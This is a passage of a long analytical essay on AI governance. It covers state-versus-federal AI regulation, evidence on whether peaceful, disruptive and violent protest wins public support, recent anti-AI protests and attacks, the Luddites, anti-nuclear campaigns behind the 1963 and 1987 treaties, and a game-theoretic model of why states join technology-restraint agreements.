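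Trump signed another executive order the same day. It led the Justice Department to merge the task force that challenges state AI laws into a larger one, aimed mainly at criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. The larger task force took over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, so the federal government can still sue a state whose law is stricter than the accord.

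### The case for light regulation

Supporters of light regulation begin with the harm that delay would do. If AI helped to discover a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed it by a year would lead to 100,000 deaths, and nobody could name the people who died. Officials get the blame for approving a dangerous product but rarely for delaying a useful one, so they have reason to be too cautious. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The argument about delay is stronger against a pause or compulsory licences than against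 a duty to publish a safety plan, which causes very little delay.

Rivalry with China gives them a second argument. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful systems will still exist, but they will belong to a government that its citizens cannot vote out. People who fear AI should dislike that result at least as much as people who do not. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said after the election that "beat China" had not resonated with voters, though that does not make the argument wrong. The argument does depend on how much a given rule slows the leading companies. Amodei also fears an authoritarian lead, but he still wants legal limits on speed.

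The industry's third complaint is that state rules conflict. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. At a Washington debate, Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A large company can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may withdraw from the state.

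This is a good argument for one standard on matters such as age checks, but a much weaker one against laws on frontier AI, which exempt small companies. Fiefia's bill in Utah and the FRONTIER Act both apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The states' requirements also overlap, so a company could probably satisfy most of them with one thorough safety plan.

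A single standard also doesn't have to be weak. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said in the same debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Schruers said that pre-emption was not an objective "for its own sake" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. The two could in principle support the same bill, but they would still have to settle whether states could go further afterwards, since the floor that Trahan proposes would let the differences between states grow again.

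Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposes even a temporary freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The speed of AI development also supports the industry's case, since a detailed rule written for 2026 models might make little sense for 2029 models.

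## What protest, disruption and violence do to public support

Groups such as PauseAI cannot match the super PACs' money, but they can organise protests. Whether protests win people over is hard to measure, because large ones tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. A district that holds a big rally one year and votes with the protesters the next might have done so anyway. To get round this problem, some researchers use differences in the weather, which change the size of crowds for reasons unrelated to politics. Others run experiments that randomly assign people to read about different kinds of protest.

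### Peaceful rallies and votes

On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 Americans attended the first large national rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared places that had the same chance of rain in April but had different weather that day. Fewer people turned out where it rained, and there is no other obvious reason why a wet day in 2009 would change votes in 2010. The effect of protest is then roughly:

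effect per protester = (difference in votes between dry and wet places) ÷ (difference in protesters between them)

By the main estimate, each additional 0.1% of the local population that protested raised the Republican share of the 2010 vote by 1.9 percentage points. In a district of 700,000 people where 200,000 vote, 700 more protesters would mean about 3,800 more Republican votes, or roughly five per protester. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

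Five votes per protester is a surprisingly large effect. The researchers ran the same test with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a cumulative effect as large. But the calculation assumes that rain affected the vote only by keeping people at home. If it also made the rallies shorter or gloomier, the true effect per protester is smaller, although the rallies still affected the vote.

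The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues that protest works by revealing to politicians and the public what the protesters privately know or believe. Her theory does not fit this result well, since a crowd that is large because of good weather reveals nothing about local opinion. Madestam and colleagues think that people who met at the rallies went on to organise and persuade others.

### Violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s

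In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that nonviolent protest influenced news coverage and speeches in Congress, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, coverage and political debate turned towards restoring order.

Nonviolent and violent protests also moved votes in opposite directions. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6–2.5% higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, and may have decided that year's presidential election. The estimate for violence again relies on rainfall, this time in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. The claim about the election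 is much safer if the true shift was near 7.9% than if it was near 1.5%.

The political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that these findings may not apply today, because racial politics has changed and the 1960s riots destroyed far more than recent ones.

### Disruption that stops short of violence

Most direct action against AI companies has been disruptive but not violent. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on "extreme protest", meaning protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Examples included blocking highways and vandalising property, for causes on the left and the right. Participants supported a movement less when it used such tactics, and in five of the six experiments their reactions to the tactics also made them less supportive of the cause itself.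 They considered the actions immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so identified less with the movement. Their prior politics made little difference to the results.

The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The dilemma in the title is that disruption also attracts attention and puts pressure on institutions, though that claim comes from earlier research. Activists may not see the dilemma. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the paper, found that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected them to win people over.

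James Ozden, who studies protest movements, objects that everyone in a protest experiment reads about the protest, whereas most people never hear of a peaceful march. He argues that disruption can do more good overall because many more people see it, even if it persuades a smaller share of them (Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*). This works only if a disruptive protest still gains some support from the average viewer. If it loses support, a bigger audience makes the loss worse.

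Later research on climate protest has found more favourable effects from disruption. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than moderate ones did. Participants turned against the disruptive activists, but not against climate action. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, researchers showed people press articles about British environmental activism, most of them about Just Stop Oil. They concluded that the activism probably helped overall, because they gave more weight to its effect on support for policy than to its effect on whether people identified as environmentalists. Because they were unsure, they polled twelve colleagues. Six leaned towards their view, one leaned the other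 way and five thought the matter too uncertain to call.

These studies all find that disruptive groups make themselves less popular, but their findings differ on whether support for the cause also falls. This may be because most people in the climate studies already had a settled view of climate change, which a single protest could not easily change.

### Whether a radical flank helps moderates

A movement's radical flank is the part that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might make the whole movement look unreasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same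 movement also had a radical one, but only when the radical group's tactics were extreme, not just its demands. The moderates seemed less extreme when compared with people who destroyed property.

For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about two protest movements. In a British experiment with 485 participants, about sustainable food at a university, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 participants, about fracking, it reduced support for the radicals without clearly helping anyone. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. None of these four experiments found that moderates lost support, but participants in all four were told which group had done what, and readers of news reports about "AI protesters" often aren't.

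### What carries over to AI

None of these studies tested protests against AI, and the movement differs from the earlier ones in several ways, including its much smaller crowds. Even a generous guess of 5,000 people for the October walkout is about 1% of the lowest estimate for the Tea Party rallies. An effect that spreads through people meeting at rallies will be small if few attend.

The Tea Party and the civil rights movement could also move votes towards one party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and concluded that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. A protest against AI may therefore persuade people without changing how they vote. The anti-AI movement may even benefit, because it can still recruit from both sides of politics.

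The nonviolent civil rights protesters Wasow studied gained the most support when the authorities attacked them, sometimes on camera. Police have mostly given AI protesters citations or led them away, which wins little sympathy. AI campaigners also start with more public agreement than civil rights protesters had, since most Americans already want AI regulated. They therefore need to make people care more about the issue without becoming disliked themselves.

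Campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops may be a closer match, because they also opposed a new technology whose worst harms were still in the future. The forum post *Go Mobilize* notes that small protests against both GM crops and AI drew far more coverage than their size would suggest. But it predicts that AI companies will be harder to influence than biotech firms, because they care less about short-term profit. It also says AI protesters lack political allies, which is less true now that the House has an AI safety caucus.

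### Hunger strikes, blockades and interruptions

The least disruptive direct action, such as a hunger strike, harms only the person who takes it. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic stop developing AGI. Reporters covered the strike, but Pi and colleagues found no report of any dialogue between him and the company.

In September 2026, a member of Pull the Plug, a group that interrupts events, climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were, at best, "completely incompetent". The video drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of the Guardian's report. Likes come mostly from people who already agree, so they are better evidence of reach among sympathisers than of changed minds.

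Stop AI has gone further by blocking offices. On 22 February 2025 its members blocked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and refused to move to the public pavement when police asked. In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of four offences, including trespassing and unlawful assembly (CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026)). The judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from the building.

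Kaufmyn had argued necessity, the defence that someone may break a law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the 2023 pause letter, testified for her. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* reports that the jury rejected the defence. The defence normally also requires an immediate danger and no lawful alternative, so the verdict does not show that the jurors thought AI was safe. The trial gave Stop AI publicity, and one supporter, the AI safety researcher David Krueger, said Kaufmyn might be remembered as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". But only about 20 people came to the group's press conference after the sentence. Kaufmyn said there that Stop AI was turning its attention from company executives to San Francisco's legislators and would try to persuade them to stop the companies.

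Fournes of PauseAI called direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets companies portray the movement as criminal. The experiments mostly support him on the popularity of the disruptive groups themselves. But if Simpson and colleagues are right, Pull the Plug's interruptions could help PauseAI by making it look moderate by comparison. For that to happen, the public would have to tell the two groups apart, which is harder after they organised a march together.

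### Vandalism and attacks on people

In September 2026 vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company. They left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix mention another attack, on a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and class both as property damage rather than violence against people. Far-left and anarchist groups have also claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany, citing both AI and the climate.

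In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The same month, shots were fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician, apparently over plans for data centres. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, thinks anti-AI violence will probably become more common if governments ignore demands for accountability. There have been too few attacks to confirm a trend.

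The attacks do not seem to have reduced public concern about AI. Pew's survey two months later found about the same level of concern as in the previous three years. This fits the finding that people blame the activists rather than the cause, but Pew did not ask about campaign groups. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home, much as Fournes would have expected.

Stop AI had already faced the possibility of violence by one of its own members. One of the group's leaders said that its co-founder Sam Kirchner punched him late in 2025 during an argument about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Other members feared he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the police and the company, which locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

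Stop AI put people's safety ahead of its reputation by issuing the warning, which was bound to produce headlines linking the group with violence. It also showed that activists who block doors can refuse to tolerate violence. But a group can only expel its own members and report people it knows about, so it has no such control over a stranger who has read its website.

### The Luddites

People who attack AI facilities invite comparison with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The Luddites opposed particular machines and uses of machines, not machinery in general. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire had worked with mechanical frames for generations, but objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods, cut pay and hire people who had not served an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did their job.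 The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal and few workers could vote, so workers had few lawful ways to bargain.

Many neighbours protected the Luddites, and for months magistrates could hardly find a witness. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, Luddites murdered a Yorkshire mill owner, William Horsfall, which seems to have reduced sympathy for the Luddites among better-off people. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

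The knitters won some temporary pay rises. The House of Commons passed a bill to regulate their trade in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved production to Devon, much as a data centre developer might move to another state. The machines spread, and most of the cloth finishers' work disappeared.

The Luddites' demands were closer to those of today's unions and artists than to a ban on superintelligence. Machine-breaking may not have caused their defeat, since peaceful petitions failed too. Opponents of AI can now use elections, courts and planning boards, so they have much less reason than the Luddites to try violence and more to lose from it.

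### How the targets of protest respond

Public support alone does not decide whether a company gives way. Pi and colleagues sorted organisations' responses in the 43 AI disputes they studied into six types: denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who could challenge them, defending the system, keeping information secret, and making small or late concessions. Air Canada denied responsibility by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate a customer.

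Protesters won quickly when the harm was obvious and the organisation had an easy alternative. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British A-level grades, and protests led the government to restore teachers' assessments within days. Google could drop Project Maven by letting a contract lapse. But its later cloud contract with Israel forbids it to withdraw services, and employees who protested against that contract have not succeeded.

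A legal victory may also change little. Disabled people in Idaho sued in 2012 over a secret formula that cut their care budgets and won a settlement in 2017. The state had still not fully complied in 2026. European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but it has avoided paying most of that by arguing that the regulators have no authority over it.

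The researchers coded 16 of the 43 disputes as ending at least partly with an organisation abandoning a system, project or practice, and six as bringing only symbolic change or none, including the hunger strike against Anthropic and the 2023 pause letter. Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because the harms had not happened yet and a pause threatened the industry's main business. They suggest that campaigners in this position may do better to collect evidence and win procedural rights first. But people who expect catastrophe within a few years do not think they have time for this.

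The 16 abandonments can't be treated as a success rate because of how Pi and colleagues chose their cases. They found them in earlier studies, news reports and a database of AI incidents, which they searched for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit". They reduced 87 candidates to 43 and stopped when new cases no longer added new patterns. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of response exist, but it misses unreported disputes, including complaints that companies ignored and problems they quietly fixed. Some of the coding is also doubtful. The table of results records compensation in a wage dispute at McDonald's and treats the case as settled within a year, but the paper's summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

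## What anti-nuclear movements changed in arms control

Campaigners who want a treaty on AI have to persuade at least two governments that distrust each other, which is harder than getting one company to drop a contract. Opponents of nuclear weapons tried this twice on a large scale. The first campaign wanted an end to nuclear testing, but a 1963 treaty banned only some tests. The second wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals. They never did, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to either treaty.

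### Fallout in milk and teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of the crew died that September. Atomic scientists had been warning since 1945 about a nuclear war that had not happened, but fallout from tests was landing on people in peacetime.

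Parents worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive substance chemically similar to calcium. It passes from grass into cows' milk and settles in the growing bones and teeth of children who drink it. In December 1958, a group of physicians and scientists in St Louis, Missouri, began asking families to send in their children's baby teeth for testing. About 55,000 people born between 1945 and 1966 gave teeth, according to *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, a 2025 study that traced some of the donors.

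The Baby Tooth Survey's most famous result came too late to influence President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though the survey often gets credit for helping to persuade him. Children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born in 1950, but children start losing these teeth at about six, so nobody could have known this until the end of the decade. The first results, published in 1961, did show levels rising in children born in the early 1950s. But before 1963 the survey probably mattered more because it gave thousands of families a personal reason to follow the argument about testing.

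The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1954, organised a petition by scientists for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He gave it to the United Nations in January 1958, signed by himself and 9,234 others, according to Oregon State University's catalogue of his papers. Time put the eventual total at 11,021 scientists from 49 countries, more than 200 of them Soviet. The magazine plainly disliked Pauling, but it made one good objection, that the petition did not mention inspection. Disputes over inspection then held up the test-ban negotiations for five years.

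Those negotiations began in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they talked. President Eisenhower had been open to arms control but preferred his own ideas. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that protest at home and abroad led Eisenhower's administration to give a test ban top priority. The pause in testing lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks, and in November about 50,000 women protested in 60 American cities.

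### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The talks stalled over underground tests because instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Tests in the atmosphere did not require inspectors because other countries could detect them from outside.

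In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and afterwards both leaders wanted to show that they could agree on something. They gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and needed no inspectors. Kennedy (1963), in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, called it the "first concrete result of eighteen years of effort" to limit the arms race.

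The Senate still had to approve the treaty. Common Dreams (2013) reports that Kennedy thought "a near miracle was needed" and backed a citizens' committee, coordinated by the peace activist Norman Cousins, to win the public over. By this stage the president was seeking the movement's help at least as much as the movement was pressing him. Common Dreams also reports that 80% of the public opposed the treaty in August. That is hard to believe, because *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) had reported the opposite a month earlier. Letters to Congress did run heavily against the treaty at first, and the 80% figure may come from confusing those letters with a poll. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

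The governments had been discussing a test ban for four years before the missile crisis, so the crisis helps to explain why they reached agreement in 1963, but not why they began talking. Protest explains that better, though it had much less influence on the terms. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive list world opinion among the concerns behind the American position, alongside pressure from allies and the state of the Soviet nuclear programme. This fits Knopf's general finding that protesters can get a subject onto the agenda but have little say over details once serious bargaining starts.

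The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved testing underground, where it became routine. The United States carried out more than 700 further tests before it stopped in 1992. Fallout fell sharply, although France and China had not signed and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Parents who had joined the campaign because of contaminated milk had largely got what they wanted, so people who wanted disarmament lost most of their allies. The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that large movements usually fade when governments seem to be handling the problem, whether or not they have solved it.

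### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to American peace groups that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would fall behind by stopping, and reductions could come later.

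Voters could understand a freeze without knowing one missile from another. Asking both sides to stop also meant that supporters did not have to agree on who had started the arms race or which weapons were worst, as Meyer points out in "How the Cold War Was Really Won". Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups, then large organisations, then the general public, before entering elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot earlier than planned, in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns, including in districts that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day.

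Reagan's election did more for the movement than any tactic. A disarmament rally in New York drew about 15,000 people in the late 1970s, while one on 12 June 1982 drew nearly a million, by Wittner's count. In between, Reagan raised military spending to a peacetime record, and his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Meyer thinks such changes explain the size of anti-nuclear movements better than changes in what activists do. Experts who lose the argument inside government also look for support outside it, which gives activists well-informed allies.

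In the autumn of 1982 the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of American voters. It won in nine of the states and lost in only three of the local votes. Polls in 1983 found 72% in favour and 20% against. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution that spring after more than a year of debate, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Some members of Congress supported the freeze mainly to criticise Reagan. The Democrats adopted it for the 1984 election, but Reagan won 49 states and the movement shrank quickly.

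Meyer (1993) had earlier blamed part of this decline on the American system of government, arguing that it splits up and absorbs movements by giving challengers many places to take part, often without much effect. The freeze won hundreds of votes in town meetings and city councils, which had no authority over nuclear weapons.

### Protests against the missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 new American nuclear missiles in five western European countries, starting in 1983. In the meantime, it would seek negotiations over the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union was already deploying. Bunk's *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty* describes the marches of 1981 and 1983 against this plan as the largest rallies in postwar European history.

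Most West German protesters condemned the Soviet missiles too and wanted both sides to have none. Activists in Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's own party pressed him to take arms control seriously, and he proposed a "zero option", in which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s. Meyer traces the idea directly to the movement's banners. Reagan made it his official offer in November 1981. According to Meyer, Reagan's officials agreed only once they were sure the Soviet Union would refuse. At a discussion summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, called the offer a ploy to win public support for deploying NATO's missiles.

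The Soviet Union did refuse. The missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and at that point the protesters had lost.

New Zealanders had more success. Protesters there had been paddling out to meet American warships since the 1970s, and the Labour Party won the 1984 election after promising to ban ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The prime minister, David Lange, looked for a compromise, but his party made him keep the promise. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut intelligence sharing, but did not impose trade sanctions. Public support for the ban rose from about 50% in 1982 to 76% in March 1985. New Zealand could act alone because neither superpower depended on it, whereas West Germany, on the front line, had much less freedom.

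### From Reagan's change of tone to the 1987 treaty

In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. But he kept attacking the freeze, and that November he claimed foreign agents had helped start it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the movement. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that he had led a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies who campaigned against the freeze. In autumn 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

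Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, signalled at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that he would accept the zero option, as The Nation recalls. Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* calls it the first treaty to eliminate an entire class of weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soon afterwards a peace activist addressed a German Green Party conference, expecting the delegates to be delighted, but many were confused because they still thought of the missiles as the fight they had lost in 1983.

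### Who or what produced the treaty

Wittner gives the movement most of the credit. He argues that it forced Reagan to change his language and then his policy. He says it also converted Gorbachev, who often met its leaders and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Wittner goes too far when he says the freeze campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The superpowers had stopped building new weapons by then, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed.

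Knopf and Meyer make the weaker claim that protest changed what was politically safe for American leaders. In their account, Reagan had wanted to finish his build-up before negotiating, but the freeze movement made him start earlier and work out proposals sooner. Congress also became harder to persuade on new missiles. Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) tested part of this statistically and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons. Such tests are hard to interpret because a frightening arms race can increase both protest and politicians' nervousness even if neither affects the other.

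Defenders of Reagan's policy say that the missiles produced the treaty. They argue that the Soviet Union had no reason to give up its SS-20s until NATO could trade away its new Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, NATO would have had nothing to trade. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) also warns that disarmament campaigns may weaken only one side, because they affect democracies much more than dictatorships.

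Others credit Gorbachev. He needed to cut military spending, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. He also accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. NuclearBan.US, a campaign group, agrees that the marches were not responsible. It sees no change in American nuclear policy between 1981 and 1984 and suggests that boycotts of weapons companies later in the decade may have mattered more, though boycotts of American companies do not explain why Gorbachev agreed to the treaty.

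The order of events rules out the simplest version of each explanation. Reagan changed his tone three years before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot have caused that change. The missiles arrived in 1983 and Soviet leaders responded by leaving the talks, so deployment was not enough by itself. They agreed to return in January 1985, however, two months before Gorbachev took over. The American movement had nearly vanished by 1987, so it was not pressing anyone when the treaty was signed.

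Better evidence would have to come from private records, since leaders rarely admit to giving in to protesters. The 1981 papers of Reagan's officials could show whether they would have offered the zero option without the European protests. Riveles's account suggests they would not have, because it describes the offer as a ploy to win over the public, which makes sense only if public opposition was a problem. The most useful Soviet records would be of the leadership's discussions in 1986 and 1987. Frequent talk of the Pershings' flight time would favour the build-up as the explanation, while frequent talk of Western opinion or the budget would favour the others. Gorbachev's statements support more than one explanation, because he thanked the peace movement but also compared the Pershings to a pistol at his country's head.

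Most likely, the movement got the zero option proposed, the deployment gave it some bargaining value, and Gorbachev chose to accept it. If so, the protesters helped bring about a treaty partly because they failed to stop the deployment. They could not have planned that, and a different Soviet leader might not have accepted the offer.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants is close to Forsberg's freeze and has the same weakness. Reagan's administration answered the freeze by accusing the Soviet Union of breaking treaties, and an AI company or an American president can just as easily say that China would cheat. The National Institute's worry also applies, because PauseAI can march in San Francisco and London, but independent groups in China cannot put the same pressure on Xi Jinping.

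In the 1980s two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, and each could have ordered production to stop. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government would have to bind its own companies before it could promise anything to another government. But campaigners have more ways to put pressure on AI companies, which need customers, scarce researchers and permission to build data centres. A boycott would make more sense against them than it did against missile factories, which did not sell to the public.

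The public also has more to lose from restricting AI than it had from restricting nuclear weapons, which had no everyday use. Many voters already use tools such as ChatGPT. A pause on frontier models would not take those tools away, but it would delay better ones, and opponents of a pause would say so often. Campaigners against AI also have nothing quite like the baby teeth that showed children were absorbing strontium-90. Reports of chatbots harming children come closest, but they do not measure the risk of extinction.

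Governments could count missile silos by satellite, and the INF Treaty let inspectors visit bases and watch missiles being destroyed. A trained AI model is harder to monitor because it is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. The largest data centres are easier to find, but their size does not show what their computers are training.

With the test ban, governments prohibited the tests that frightened people and were easy to detect, but carried on with the rest. They might similarly set strict rules on releasing AI models to the public while companies go on using stronger ones internally to build their successors. That might satisfy many worried people, and groups such as PauseAI would then have to continue without them.

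The movements also differ in size. The 1982 rally was about 200 times as large as even a generous estimate of the October 2026 walkout, although the country then had roughly a third fewer people. The gap may not be permanent, since the disarmament rally of the late 1970s was small too. But the freeze campaign spread through churches, unions and professional bodies that endorsed the freeze itself. Most of the organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration have instead endorsed a long list of principles and have not asked their members to march.

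In 1982 a third of the electorate could vote on a single national demand, a nuclear freeze, whereas the local measures of November 2026 were about data centres, not AI itself. McFarlane said the White House took the freeze seriously because it threatened both congressional funding for new weapons and Reagan's re-election. Few politicians yet face such a threat from PauseAI, though some now face one from people who live near data centres.

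## Why states join or stay out of agreements to restrain a technology

A president who wanted to freeze frontier AI would need other governments to agree and keep their word, and no world authority can force them to. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists worked out what this requires mainly by studying pollution. The history of nuclear weapons since 1946 is a test of how well their reasoning applies to a dangerous technology.

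### Why few states join

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how much a treaty can achieve when each state can free ride on the others, as Olson's marchers do. A simple version of the argument has N identical states. A state that refrains from some harmful activity bears a cost c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Suppose that b is less than c, so no state would refrain alone, and that c is less than N × b, so all would be better off if all refrained.

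States that join the treaty act in their joint interest. A state that restrains itself loses c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. If the treaty has k members, each member's restraint benefits the group by k × b, so members restrain themselves only if k × b is at least c. Each member then gains k × b − c, while each outsider gains k × b without losing anything.

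A member thinking of leaving has to ask what the others would do. If they would carry on refraining, it saves c and loses only b, so it leaves. It stays only if its departure would leave too few members for restraint to be worthwhile, because the treaty would then collapse and it would lose everything. The only stable treaty is therefore the smallest one worth having:

stable number of members = the smallest whole number not less than c ÷ b

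In a model with 20 states, each state that restrains a technology loses 4.5 units of benefit but provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. Five states join, because that is the smallest group whose members each gain more than they lose. A sixth would lose 4.5 units to gain 1 more, so it stays out. If each state's restraint instead provides 2 units to every state, three members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and only three join.

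| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| States that join | 5 | 3 |
| Gain to each member | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain to each outsider | 5 | 6 |
| Gain to each state if all 20 joined | 15.5 | 35.5 |

The 20 states together get 25% of the possible gain in the first case and 15% in the second, so the treaty falls further short when restraint is more valuable. Barrett's own two models are more elaborate, and in one of them countries respond to each other repeatedly, but he concluded from both that treaties of this kind can do little when many countries share the problem.

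The result is much better when few countries matter. If there are only two states, with b = 3 and c = 4.5, the treaty is worthwhile only if both join, so both do. Frontier AI is closer to this case than climate change is, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models. But the formula assumes that each state would notice at once if the other broke the agreement, which is far from certain with AI.

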